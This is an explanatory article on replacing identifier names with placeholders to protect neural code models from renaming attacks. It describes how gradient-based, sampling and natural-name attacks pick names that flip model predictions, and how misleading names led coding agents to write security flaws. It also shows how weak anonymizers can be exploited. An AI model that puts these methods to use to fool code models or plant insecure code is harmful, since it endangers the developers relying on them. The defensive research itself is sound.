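# Replacing identifier names with placeholders to make code models immune to renaming

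## Names in source code and attacks that rename them

Identifier anonymization replaces the names a programmer chose, such as `limit` or `customerList`, with placeholders such as `VAR1` and `VAR2` before a neural network receives the program. Neural networks for code rely heavily on names, but anyone can change a name without changing what the program does, and someone who picks the new names carefully can often push a network into a wrong answer. Anonymization prevents this because the attacker's names never reach the network. It also removes the true information that most names carry, so it usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

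An identifier is a name a programmer chooses for a variable, parameter, function, type or field. Avidan and Feitelson write in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* that identifiers make up about a third of the tokens (the words and symbols in the code) and about two thirds of the characters in large open-source projects.

### One function under three sets of names

Here is a short Python function with sensible names. It counts the readings whose size, ignoring the sign, exceeds a limit.

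```python
def count_outliers(readings, limit):
    count = 0
    for reading in readings:
        if abs(reading) > limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The same function with meaningless names:

```python
def func0(var0, var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in var0:
        if abs(var3) > var1:
            var2 += 1
    return var2
```

And with misleading ones:

```python
def find_longest(words, start):
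    longest = 0
    for word in words:
        if abs(word) > start:
            longest += 1
    return longest
```

All three return the same number for the same input. A person skimming the last one would probably expect it to process words. The only sign that it doesn't is the call to `abs`, which makes no sense for a word.

A binding is one declared entity together with all the places in the program that refer to it. The binding of `count` in the first version covers three lines: the one that sets it to zero, the one that adds one to it, and the `return`. The binding's scope, the part of the program where the name refers to it, is the function body. Another function in the same file can have its own `count`, and renaming the first must not change the second.

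Consistent renaming (alpha-renaming is an older term) changes the name of a binding everywhere it occurs, without colliding with another name. If `limit` were renamed to `count`, the second line would overwrite the limit with zero, and the function would compare each reading with its own running tally. The name `abs` can't change because it is an external identifier, which Python defines outside the code shown, and a call to `var4` in its place would crash. Renaming a function also requires updating its callers elsewhere. Renaming a parameter can require this too, because a Python caller may write `limit=3` in code that the function's author may never see.

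Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) base their evaluation in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* on these distinctions. They rename only bindings defined in the snippet itself, skip cases where a name could affect run-time behaviour, and check that the syntax trees before and after differ only in the renamed tokens. They take misleading names from another, randomly chosen function. The language models they tested generally did worse as names went from informative to anonymous to misleading, and often described what the borrowed names suggested.

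Variable names can mislead people too, even when no attacker has changed them. Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from widely used Java libraries, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the six methods, they found no significant difference between the two conditions, which they attributed to poor or even misleading original names.

### What code models do and how to score them

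A code model is a neural network that takes in all or part of a program and outputs a label, a ranking or a piece of text. Some models read the program as a sequence of tokens. Others first turn it into a syntax tree (a diagram of how its expressions and statements nest) or into a graph that also links, for example, the successive uses of a variable. All of them represent names as numbers. code2vec has one learned vector for each variable name in its vocabulary. CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code and English together, would split `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict` and look up a vector for each piece. Changing a name therefore changes the model's input, and nothing in the model's computation guarantees that the output will stay the same.

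Six tasks come up repeatedly. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, provides the standard definitions for four of them: summarization, search, clone detection and vulnerability detection.

| Task | The model receives | The model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Method naming | the body of a function without its name | a name for it |
| Code summarization | a function | a short description in English |
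| Code search | a query in English and a collection of functions | the functions ranked by how well they fit |
| Clone detection | two pieces of code | whether they do the same thing |
| Variable misuse | code with a blank where a variable stood, and the variables in scope | the variable that belongs there |
| Vulnerability detection | a function | whether it has a flaw that an attacker could exploit |

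Variable misuse is a bug in which the programmer used the wrong one of the variables in scope. A model that is good at filling in blanked-out variables can find such bugs where its prediction differs from what the programmer wrote.

Accuracy is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly. It gives no credit for partly correct method names, so researchers who work on method naming split names into words and compute precision (the share of predicted words that are correct) and recall (the share of correct words that the model predicted). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, give the example of a method whose real name is `computeResult`. The prediction `compute` has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, for an F1 of 67%. The prediction `compute_model_result` has a precision of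 67% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 80%.

For search the usual score is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, the average over all queries $Q$ of 1 divided by the position of the right result:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_q}$$

If three queries have their right results in first, second and fourth place, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58.

Robustness is the share of a model's correct answers that an attack fails to change. Some researchers report the complement, the attack success rate. Both measures exclude examples the model got wrong before the attack, so a model can be robust and still inaccurate.

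### Searching for the name that breaks the model

Renaming variables can change many models' predictions even when no search is used to choose the new names. Rabin and colleagues took Java methods, renamed one variable at a time to something like `var0`, and compared models' predictions of the method's name before and after, over some 1.8 million renamed versions. code2vec changed its prediction in 44.85% of cases. GGNN, a graph network whose nodes pass numerical messages to their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, changed its prediction in 33.39%. When the parameter `other` in one comparison method became `var0`, code2vec's prediction changed from `compareTo` to `getCount`. These percentages overstate the harm somewhat, because they include predictions that were already wrong, and wrong predictions were much less stable. Among the methods that GGNN had named correctly, at most 8.58%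 changed under any of the six kinds of rewriting that Rabin and colleagues tried.

A renaming attack starts from a program that the model gets right and searches for new names that make it go wrong. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. There are far too many combinations of names to try them all, so the methods differ mainly in how they decide what to try next. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers, also makes the usual distinction between white-box methods, which need access to the model's internals, and black-box methods, which do not.

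The best-known white-box method is DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), which Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, built by turning the training procedure around. Training computes how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, would change if each weight of the network moved a little, and then moves the weights so that the loss falls. DAMP holds the weights still and asks the same question about the name. It writes the name as a vector $\bar v$ with one entry for every name in the vocabulary, 1 for the current name and 0 for all the rest, and takes a step that makes the loss go up:

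$$v' = \bar v + \eta\,\nabla_{\bar v} J(\theta, c, y)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $c$ the program, $y$ the right answer and $\eta$ the step size. The result of the step no longer represents a single name, so DAMP picks the entry with the highest value, renames the variable to the corresponding name, and runs the model to see whether its answer has changed. If it hasn't, DAMP repeats the step from the new name. A targeted attack flips the sign, so that the step lowers the loss computed with the attacker's chosen answer in place of $y$.

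In one of their examples a Java method sorts an array, and code2vec names it `sort` with 98.54% confidence. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` makes the prediction `contains`, with 99.97%. The results over whole test sets, for untargeted attacks that rename a single variable, were these:

| Model | Task | Robustness to random changes of name | Robustness to DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | method naming | 34.10% | 6.00% |
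| GGNN | variable misuse | 96.24% | 57.99% |
| GNN-FiLM | variable misuse | 95.56% | 83.55% |

The random attacks had as many tries as DAMP, so the gap between the columns comes from DAMP's use of the gradient. Comparing the rows is harder. code2vec chooses among roughly 200,000 possible method names and the graph networks among two to five variables, so code2vec has many more ways to go wrong. The attack on the graph networks is also more restricted, since it may rename only a variable that is neither the right answer nor the wrong one. It can still succeed. In one C# program, renaming a local variable in a different method to `scsqbhj` made GGNN fill a blank with the wrong field. The two graph networks share a task, and GNN-FiLM held up better on it even though the attack on it took up to ten steps instead of three. Yefet and colleagues suspect that GNN-FiLM, whose messages depend on both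 ends of a link in the graph, makes more use of program structure and less of names, but they did not test that explanation.

DAMP needs gradients from the model under attack or a similar one. The Metropolis–Hastings Modifier (MHM), introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), needs only the model's output probabilities. In each round, MHM picks one identifier in the program at random, draws a replacement from a large vocabulary, and computes the probability the model now gives to wrong answers. It divides this probability by its previous value to decide whether to keep the new name. If the model's confidence in the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, and MHM keeps the change, as it does whenever the ratio is above 1. If confidence rises from 0.8 back to 0.9, the ratio is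 one half, and MHM keeps the change half of the time. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape dead ends.

Zhang and colleagues tried MHM on models that classify C and C++ programs by which of 104 exercises they solve. It fooled an LSTM, a network that processes tokens in order, on 71.3% of the programs it attacked, and ASTNN, which processes syntax trees, on 92.1%. ASTNN was fooled more often even though it was more accurate without an attack, at 98.2% against 92.9%. One of the successful changes suggests why an accurate model can be fooled. MHM renamed a variable from `sushu`, Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`. The original name is close to a label for the exercise.

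A human reviewer would spot many of these names. MHM fooled a model by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in a small C function that checks whether a buffer is empty. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue for an attack that uses only natural-looking names. Its method, ALERT, fooled the same model by renaming `buffer` to `queue`. ALERT uses a pre-trained code model to generate substitutes that fit the context, and keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original name. It then renames variables greedily, starting with those that most affect the attacked model's confidence. If that fails, it uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates sets of renamings. Four programmers rated the results for naturalness, giving ALERT's names close to 4 out of 5 and MHM's about 2.

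The attack still worked with names restricted this way. Against CodeBERT, ALERT succeeded on 53.62% of examples in vulnerability detection and 27.79% in clone detection. Against GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also uses the flow of data between variables, the figures were 76.95% and 7.96%. Part of the wide gap between tasks may have little to do with names. Before the attack, both models were right only about 64% of the time on vulnerabilities, against about 97% on clones, and a barely correct answer is easy to change. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the supply of candidate names from the search through them, tried many combinations of the two, and found one that beat ALERT by up to 22.57%.

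### Coding agents

All of these attacks change an answer about existing code. Names can also lead AI coding agents, which read existing code in order to write more of it, to write insecure code. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) renamed identifiers in Python files from popular open-source projects so that the names hinted at an insecure approach. The files contained no instructions to the agent and no faulty statements, and they behaved as before. Six coding agents, all running the mid-sized open-weight model Qwen-3.5-27B, then filled in a missing part. On average, they wrote code with the intended security flaw in 31.1% of cases, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

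The rate was zero with the original names, but Chang and colleagues had kept only files on which ten trial runs produced no such flaw. The comparison with random and neutral names is more informative, and it shows that the choice of names has an effect well beyond that of renaming itself. The size of the effect varies with the agent and the model. The rate ranged from 23.4% to 56.0% across the six agents, and averaged 22.3% across ten models in three of the agents.

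### Two ways to respond

One defense is to train the model on attacked programs. Zhang and colleagues added 2,000 successfully attacked programs to the training data and retrained their two models from scratch. MHM's success rate then fell from 71.3% to 46.4% on the LSTM and from 92.1% to 54.7% on ASTNN, and the models lost almost no accuracy. But the attack they had trained against still fooled them on about half of the programs, and the training doesn't guarantee resistance to a better search.

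The other response is to replace the names with placeholders before the model receives the program. If `array`, `ttypes` and every other candidate name become the same placeholder, no renaming the attacker tries will change the model's input. The model then has to use only the loops and comparisons to recognize that a method sorts an array.

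## How a program's names are replaced with placeholders

An anonymizer is a program that rewrites code before a model receives it. Most of its work lies in finding out which words in the code refer to the same thing. Plain search-and-replace goes wrong even on a function as short as this one, which computes how far a price has fallen:

```python
def price_drop(old, new):
    drop = old - new
    if drop < 0:
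        drop = 0
    print("drop:", drop)
    return drop
```

The word `drop` occurs seven times here. Five of those are the local variable, one is in the function's name, and one is in text that the function prints. Search-and-replace would change all seven, so the function would print something different.

### From names to placeholders

The anonymizer first parses the code into a syntax tree. Names and quoted strings are different kinds of node, so the anonymizer can leave the `drop` inside the quotation marks unchanged.

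It then links each use of a name to a declaration. It walks through the tree, keeping a list of the enclosing scopes, and looks up each name from the innermost scope outward. In a Python function, parameters and assignments declare names, so the `old` on the second line refers to the first parameter, and every later `drop` refers to the variable assigned there. The lookup for `print` finds no declaration, so `print` is an external identifier. If the same file defined its own `print` function, `print` would be a binding instead.

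The next decision is which bindings to replace. The anonymizer can replace more than an attacker can, because nobody needs to run the anonymized copy. Breaking a caller in another file by renaming a parameter, for example, does no harm. The anonymizer could even replace `print`, but the name is worth keeping because it accurately indicates what the function does and an attacker can't simply change it. Fields are harder to classify, because whether `size` in `item.size` is the programmer's own name depends on what `item` is, and that is often unclear from Python code.

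Researchers who build test sets from anonymized code sometimes run the code. In *When Names Disappear*, for example, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) run their renamed programs to check that the behaviour hasn't changed.

What remains is to hand out placeholders and write them into the code. One common rule numbers the bindings in the order in which they first appear, with separate counts for functions and variables. For `price_drop` it gives this:

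```python
def FUN1(VAR1, VAR2):
    VAR3 = VAR1 - VAR2
    if VAR3 < 0:
        VAR3 = 0
    print("drop:", VAR3)
    return VAR3
```

Now suppose an attacker has renamed everything in the original so that it looks like a tax calculation:

```python
def add_tax(total, rate):
    result = total - rate
    if result < 0:
        result = 0
    print("drop:", result)
    return result
```

The anonymizer comes across `add_tax` first, then `total`, `rate` and `result`. These are new names for the same four bindings, in the same places:

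| Original name | Attacker's name | Lines | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price_drop` | `add_tax` | 1 | `FUN1` |
| `old` | `total` | 1, 2 | `VAR1` |
| `new` | `rate` | 1, 2 | `VAR2` |
| `drop` | `result` | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | `VAR3` |

The output is exactly the same text as before. A rule that produces the same output for every consistently renamed version of a program is called a canonicalization.

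The string `"drop:"` appears in both versions and still hints at what the function is for. Comments can reveal even more. Many anonymizers therefore delete comments and replace strings and numbers with placeholders of their own.

Some published anonymizers skip the lookup and give one placeholder to each distinct name. This is simpler, but it merges variables that share a name. *DeepFix* (Gupta, Pal and colleagues, 2017) describes a mapping of this sort in a system that repairs students' C programs. Those programs didn't compile, which makes a reliable lookup difficult. One of the paper's examples has a loop counter `i` in `main` and another `i` in `pow`, and this mapping would give both the same placeholder. Renaming only the second one to `k` would then change the anonymized text but not the program's behavior. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) deals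 with a similar confusion between variables of the same name by first giving every declared variable a unique name.

A tool that returns code to a user, rather than only a label, has to turn the placeholders back into names, so it keeps a map from each placeholder to the original name. Suppose a model shortens the first three lines of the body to `VAR3 = max(VAR1 - VAR2, 0)`. The tool uses the map to turn this into `drop = max(old - new, 0)`. If the model's output contained `VAR4`, which isn't in the map, the tool would have to invent a name or discard the output.

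### What each scheme preserves

Other ways to choose placeholders differ in how much they preserve. The table shows the subtraction in `price_drop` under seven schemes, next to a faulty version in which the programmer swapped the two prices. The function's parameters are still `old` and `new`, in that order.

| Scheme | `drop = old - new` | `drop = new - old` |
|---|---|---|
| One placeholder for all variables | `UNK = UNK - UNK` | `UNK = UNK - UNK` |
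| Numbers by first appearance | `VAR3 = VAR1 - VAR2` | `VAR3 = VAR2 - VAR1` |
| Random numbers from a pool | `VAR38 = VAR801 - VAR12` | `VAR38 = VAR12 - VAR801` |
| Numbers by frequency | `VAR1 = VAR2 - VAR3` | `VAR1 = VAR3 - VAR2` |
| Kind of entity | `var_c = var_a - var_b` | `var_c = var_b - var_a` |
| Type | `INT = INT - INT` | `INT = INT - INT` |
| De Bruijn indices (right-hand side only) | `%1 - %0` | `%0 - %1` |

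One method replaces every variable name with UNK, short for "unknown", which keeps only the fact that some variable stands at a given place. Two functions with the parameter list `(a, b)`, one returning `a - b` and the other `b - a`, then become the same text, although they give different results. The results differ because the parameter list fixes which value is `a`. Without it, the two expressions would differ only by an exchange of names, and a good canonicalization ought to treat them alike.

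Chirkova and Troshin (2020), in *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning*, give an example of a bug that disappears in this way:

```python
with open(myfnm) as myfp:
    data = myfnm.read()
```

The second line mistakenly reads from `myfnm`, the file's name, instead of `myfp`, the open file. If the two names become `VAR1` and `VAR2`, the code opens `VAR1` as `VAR2` and then reads from `VAR1`, which a model can learn to recognize as a mistake. If both become `UNK`, the faulty code is identical to the correct code, so no model could tell them apart.

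Some errors, such as a missing brace, don't depend on which variable is which. Gupta and colleagues trained one network for undeclared variables and another for all other errors. For the second network, they replaced every name with the single token `ID`, which raised its validation accuracy by up to 5%.

**Numbers by first appearance.** Chirkova and Troshin use the line `my_y = np.sin(my_x) + my_x`, which becomes

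```python
VAR1 = np.sin(VAR2) + VAR2
```

The repeated `VAR2` shows that the program adds a number to its own sine. With `UNK` instead, the program could be adding any two numbers. The names `np` and `sin` stay because they are common in the training data.

The numbers also carry information about order, which can spoil an experiment. Researchers often make training examples for variable misuse by putting a wrong variable in one place in correct code. Suppose they number the variables first and then change `VAR1 = f(VAR2) + VAR3` to `VAR1 = f(VAR3) + VAR3`. Normal numbering never skips from `VAR1` to `VAR3`, so a model could find the bug by looking for the gap. Chirkova and Troshin insert the bug before they assign the numbers, which removes this clue.

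**Random numbers from a fixed pool.** With random numbering, the same line might become

```python
VAR38 = np.sin(VAR801) + VAR801
```

Random numbering still shows where a name repeats, but the numbers no longer reflect the order in which names first appear. A second draw would give the same program different numbers, so this method anonymizes names without putting the program in a canonical form. Random draws also use all the placeholders about equally often, which makes training more even. Under numbering by first appearance, `VAR1` turns up in almost every snippet and `VAR60` in very few, so a model gets little training on `VAR60`. Even so, Chirkova and Troshin found that numbering by first appearance did about as well as random numbering or slightly better.

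The pool must contain at least as many placeholders as the snippet has names. If a snippet had 1,001 names and the pool had 1,000 placeholders, two variables would have to share one, and subtracting one variable from the other might become `VAR7 - VAR7`, which is always zero. Chirkova and Troshin set the pool's size to the number of tokens in the longest snippet, because a snippet can't have more names than tokens. When they tripled the pool from 1,000 to 3,000 placeholders, the MRR for code completion fell by up to 0.3 percentage points, perhaps because each placeholder then occurred less often in training.

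**Numbering by frequency** turns the most frequent name in the snippet into `VAR1`, the next most frequent into `VAR2`, and so on. In the sine example, `my_x` occurs twice and `my_y` once, so the line becomes `VAR2 = np.sin(VAR1) + VAR1`. Chirkova and Troshin got the same quality from this as from numbering by first appearance. Names can tie, as `old` and `new` do in `price_drop`, where both occur twice. If the anonymizer breaks the tie by position, the scheme still canonicalizes, but if it breaks the tie alphabetically, an attacker can swap the two placeholders by choosing names that sort the other way.

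Some placeholders show what kind of entity they replace. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, uses names such as `func_a`, `var_b`, `MACRO_c` and `class_d`. Le and colleagues use `class1`, `method1` and `var1`. Both groups do this to measure how far existing models depend on names, not as a defense. The kind is often obvious from the surrounding code, but not always. In C, `a * b;` multiplies two numbers if `a` is a variable, and declares `b` as a pointer if `a` is a type. `class_a * var_b;` can only be a declaration. Another version of *CLARC* replaces names with random strings, which removes the kind as well.

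**Replacement by type.** TRACER, the system in *Compilation Error Repair* (Ahmed, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), repairs students' C programs, as DeepFix does. It replaces each variable with its type, so the faulty line `d = (x-x1)(x-x1);` becomes `INT = (INT - INT)(INT - INT);`. The network then only has to learn that a `*` belongs between the brackets.

Types also reveal errors that numbered placeholders can hide. A beginner may write `scanf("%d", a)` to read a whole number into `a`, when C requires `&a`, the address of `a`. The error is still visible in `scanf("%d", INT)`, because `INT` stands for a whole number rather than an address. It is hidden in `scanf("%d", VAR1)`, which would be correct if `VAR1` already held an address.

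All integer variables get the same placeholder, so the original names can't be recovered exactly. TRACER compares the repaired line with the student's line, copies names over where the two agree, and picks a variable of the right type elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues give the example `xyz = 4`, where the student has forgotten the semicolon and never declared `xyz`. The network proposes `INT = LITERAL_I ;`, and if the program has integer variables `i` and `j`, then `i = 4;` and `j = 4;` both compile. TRACER produced code that compiles from 95% of the abstract repairs, but that code may not use the variable the student meant.

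### De Bruijn indices

The oldest of these schemes comes from mathematical logic. *Lambda Calculus Notation with Nameless Dummies, a Tool for Automatic Formula Manipulation* (de Bruijn, 1972) presents it as a way to save computers the work of renaming variables whenever they substitute one formula into another. The lambda calculus is a notation for unnamed functions. For example, `\x.x+1` is the function that adds 1 to its input. The backslash stands for the Greek letter lambda, and `\x` declares, or binds, the variable `x`.

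De Bruijn's idea was to remove the variable's name and write at each use how far away its binder is. Maziarz and colleagues give this example:

```text
\x.\y.x+y*7    becomes    \.\.%1+%0*7
```

The percent sign marks an index, which counts the binders between the use of a variable and that variable's own binder. There are none for `y`, so `y` becomes `%0`. There is one for `x`, the binder of `y`, so `x` becomes `%1`. De Bruijn started counting at 1. The expression `\p.\q.p+q*7` gives exactly the same result. *A simple formalization of alpha-equivalence* (2025) states that with de Bruijn indices, checking whether two expressions differ only in their bound names becomes a simple equality test. The last row of the table above treats the two parameters of `price_drop` as nested binders of this kind.

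De Bruijn claimed that the notation was good for computers and for proofs about formulas, but not that it was easy for people to read. A computer system would therefore translate formulas into the notation at the input and back at the output, much as a repair tool uses its map of placeholders to replace names and later restore them.

Free variables, which have no binder inside the expression, correspond roughly to external identifiers. De Bruijn numbered them too and kept their names in a separate ordered list. A later variant, called "locally nameless", leaves their names in place. In Maziarz and colleagues' example, `f x (\y.x+y)` becomes `f x (\.x+%0)`.

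The scheme has a drawback that `VAR1` and `VAR2` don't have. One variable can have different indices in different places:

```text
\t. foo (\x.x+t) (\y.\x.x+t)    becomes    \. foo (\.%0+%1) (\.\.%0+%2)
```

With de Bruijn indices, the variable `t` is `%1` the first time and `%2` the second, because the second use is one binder deeper. Different variables can also get the same index, so `t*(x+1)` and `y*(x+1)` can both become `%1*(%0+1)` within a single expression. The indices still identify each variable, because a reader can count back to its binder. But a network has to learn to do this counting, whereas it can match two occurrences of `VAR2` directly. Counting may be harder than matching, but indices also make expressions shorter, which *Towards a Neural Lambda Calculus* (2023) gives as a reason for trying them as input to a neural network alongside ordinary names.

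### Rare names and the size of the vocabulary

Much of the early work on placeholders for neural networks was meant to keep the vocabulary small and had little to do with attacks. Programmers constantly invent new names, and a network such as code2vec needs a vector for each. Chirkova and Troshin note that a modern dataset can contain millions of different identifiers, of which less than 1% occur more than about five times.

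The usual method was to keep the most frequent names and replace all the others with the placeholder UNK. In *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2021), about a quarter of the names and other values in the data became UNK, even with vocabularies of 50,000 to 100,000 entries.

A larger vocabulary doesn't solve the problem, because each name's vector starts out random and changes only when the name appears in training. The vector of a name that occurs three times stays close to random. In the 2020 experiments, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 names did better than one with the largest possible vocabulary. `VAR1` occurs thousands of times, so its vector is well trained. Chirkova and Troshin therefore replaced only the rare names with numbered placeholders, which is why `np` and `sin` remain in their example. This would be an incomplete defense, because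 an attacker could rename `my_x` to a frequent name, which would not be replaced.

Another way to deal with rare names is to split them into pieces, as CodeBERT does. Chirkova and Troshin decided against this because it makes the input several times longer, and the computation needed by their type of network, a transformer, grows with the square of the input length. Splitting also breaks the match between names and syntax tree nodes. It has since become standard in large language models, so vocabulary size is now a much weaker reason for using placeholders than it was in 2020.

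### Early use in program repair and vulnerability detection

DeepFix worked on programs that students had written for 93 exercises in an introductory C course. Gupta and colleagues kept keywords, types and library functions, mapped variable and function names at random to a fixed pool, and turned numbers into `NUM` and strings into `STR`. That left a vocabulary of 129 tokens. The network received a whole program with numbered lines and returned the number of one faulty line and a corrected version of that line. DeepFix used the map to put the original names back, and copied numbers and strings from the same line of the student's program. If the compiler then gave no more error messages than before, DeepFix sent the new version through the network again to look for the next error. It completely repaired 1,881 of 6,971 programs, or 27%.

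TRACER later repaired 44% of a set of the same size. Types may have contributed to the improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because Ahmed and colleagues changed other things too. In particular, they gave their network single lines near the compiler's error message instead of whole programs.

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, Tufano and colleagues (2018) used real projects rather than students' exercises. They collected about 787,000 Java bug fixes from GitHub and trained networks to turn the faulty version of a method into the fixed one. A parser identified each name as a method, variable or type, and they replaced the names with placeholders such as `METHOD_1` and `VAR_1`, numbered in order of appearance. They replaced the names in the faulty version first, then used the same mapping for the fixed version, so a name that appeared in both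 had the same placeholder.

A fix may need a name that isn't in the map from placeholders to names. In an example from Tufano and colleagues, a method should return the smallest number in a list but calls `getFirst`. The fix calls `min`, which doesn't occur in the faulty version, so it becomes `METHOD_4`, and the map has no entry for `METHOD_4`. To avoid this, the researchers left 272 very common names and values unreplaced, including `min`, `i`, `index`, `size`, `0` and `1`, and called them idioms. The networks could then write `min` directly, and the vocabulary was still only about 430 tokens. They reproduced the programmer's own fix in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on how many attempts they had.

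Anonymization also makes methods that differ only in their identifier names identical. If one copy is in the training data and another in the test data, the test becomes too easy, so Tufano and colleagues removed duplicates after replacing the names. They point out that this resembles what clone detection tools do to find similar code.

*VulDeePecker* (2018) used placeholders to look for security flaws in C and C++ programs. Many such flaws come from careless calls to library functions such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that there is room for it. For each library call, the system gathers the lines that affect the call's arguments or depend on them, even if they come from different functions, into a "code gadget". It then deletes the comments and renames the programmer's variables to `VAR1`, `VAR2` and so on, and the programmer's functions to `FUN1`, `FUN2` and so on. The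 numbering restarts in each gadget, so `VAR1` can stand for different variables in different gadgets. The name `strcpy` stays, because a flaw in how a program uses `strcpy` would be very hard to recognize without it. An LSTM then classifies each gadget as vulnerable or not. Since the output is only a label, the original names don't need to be restored.

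## Why renaming cannot change the prediction, and which attacks remain

Canonicalization stops renaming attacks completely, and the proof takes one line. Write $x$ for a program, $g$ for any consistent renaming, $c$ for the canonicalizer and $f$ for the model, which receives $c(x)$ instead of $x$. If the canonicalizer does its job, then $c(g(x)) = c(x)$, and therefore

$$f(c(g(x))) = f(c(x))$$

The model receives the same text both times, so it gives the same answer. If it samples its answers at random, two runs may still differ, but the probability of each answer stays the same. The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it holds for code2vec, a large language model or a network with random weights. It also holds if the attacker knows exactly how the canonicalizer works.

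Training on varied data gives no such guarantee, as Pei, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*. They reordered statements in ways that don't affect the result, such as turning `x=2; y=4` into `y=4; x=2`, and tested whether models still gave the same answer. CodeLlama's answers changed in 18% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%, although such models have probably seen many equivalent programs in training.

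Canonicalization makes training against renaming attacks simpler too. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, train a model on the worst version of each program that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{z\in U(x)} L(w,z,y)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the right answer, $L$ for the loss and $U(x)$ for the set of versions within the attacker's reach. The inner maximum is the expensive part, because it calls for an attack on every training example. The function `price_drop` has four bindings, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 names it has about $6\times10^{18}$ renamed versions. After canonicalization they are all the same text, and

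$$\max_{z\in U(x)} L(w,c(z),y) = L(w,c(x),y)$$

There is nothing left to search, and ordinary training on anonymized code already minimizes the worst case.

### Which programs become the same text

The property in the proof is invariance: all renamed versions of a program become the same text. A rule that turned every program into an empty file would have it too. A useful canonicalizer should also be complete, meaning that *only* renamed versions become the same text. If $x \sim y$ means that some consistent renaming turns $x$ into $y$, then

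$$\text{invariance: } x\sim y \Rightarrow c(x)=c(y) \qquad \text{completeness: } c(x)=c(y)\Rightarrow x\sim y$$

Replacing every variable with `UNK` is invariant but not complete, since it also merges `old - new` with `new - old`.

Numbering the bindings by first appearance is both invariant and complete. It is invariant because the numbering depends only on the syntax tree and the links between uses and declarations, which a consistent renaming doesn't change. It is complete because any two programs with the same anonymized text are consistent renamings of each other. They have the same tree, and each placeholder stands for one binding in each program. Giving each binding in the first program the name of the binding with the same placeholder in the second turns the first program into the second. This argument requires that no name the anonymizer keeps looks like a placeholder, so it fails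 if an external variable is actually called `VAR1`.

Completeness matters because it determines what a model can still work out from the canonical form. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general theorem that, applied to renaming, says a canonical form is enough to compute every function that ignores names exactly when some renamed version of the original program can be recovered from it. Numbered placeholders meet this condition because the anonymized `price_drop` is itself a renamed version of `price_drop` that runs, so it preserves everything that depends only on the program's behavior. The theorem concerns what some function could compute, though, and a real network may be much worse at it without the names.

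| Scheme | All renamed versions merge (invariant) | Only renamed versions merge (complete) |
|---|---|---|
| `UNK` for every variable | yes | no |
| The variable's type | yes | no |
| Numbers by first appearance, one per binding | yes | yes |
| Numbers by first appearance, one per distinct name | no | yes |
| Numbers by frequency, ties broken alphabetically | no | yes |
| Random numbers | no | yes |

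### Rules that let names back in

Each scheme that fails on invariance does so on a very small program, though all of them look reasonable. DeepFix, for example, gives one placeholder to each distinct name. This fails when two functions each have a variable called `i` and the attacker renames only one of them. The attacker can no longer choose words, but can still choose which variables share a name. Ten functions with one parameter each allow 115,975 such choices, which gives the attacker plenty to search through.

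Maziarz and colleagues prevent this by first giving every binding its own name. This step takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for a program of length $n$, so it adds almost no computing time.

Numbering by frequency fails when the anonymizer breaks ties alphabetically. In `price_drop`, `old` and `new` tie and `new` sorts first, so the subtraction becomes `VAR1 = VAR3 - VAR2`. If the attacker renames `old` to `before`, the line becomes `VAR1 = VAR2 - VAR3`. Two tied names give the attacker two texts to choose from, and five give 120.

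Some inputs have several equally good canonical forms. Ma and colleagues, who work mostly with graphs and matrices, run the model on all of these forms and average the results. This is rarely necessary for code, because the anonymizer can break ties by position.

Random placeholders have a subtler flaw. Every renamed version of a program has the same chance of becoming any particular text, so renaming doesn't change the distribution of the model's answers, and no name helps an attacker more than any other. But two submissions of the same program usually get different placeholders, and the model may answer them differently. If it is wrong on 5% of placeholder draws, an attacker who submits the unchanged program 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

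Fixing the random seed solves this, provided the seed doesn't depend on the names. If the seed is computed from the text of the file, the same file always gets the same placeholders, but every renaming produces a new draw, and the attacker can search again.

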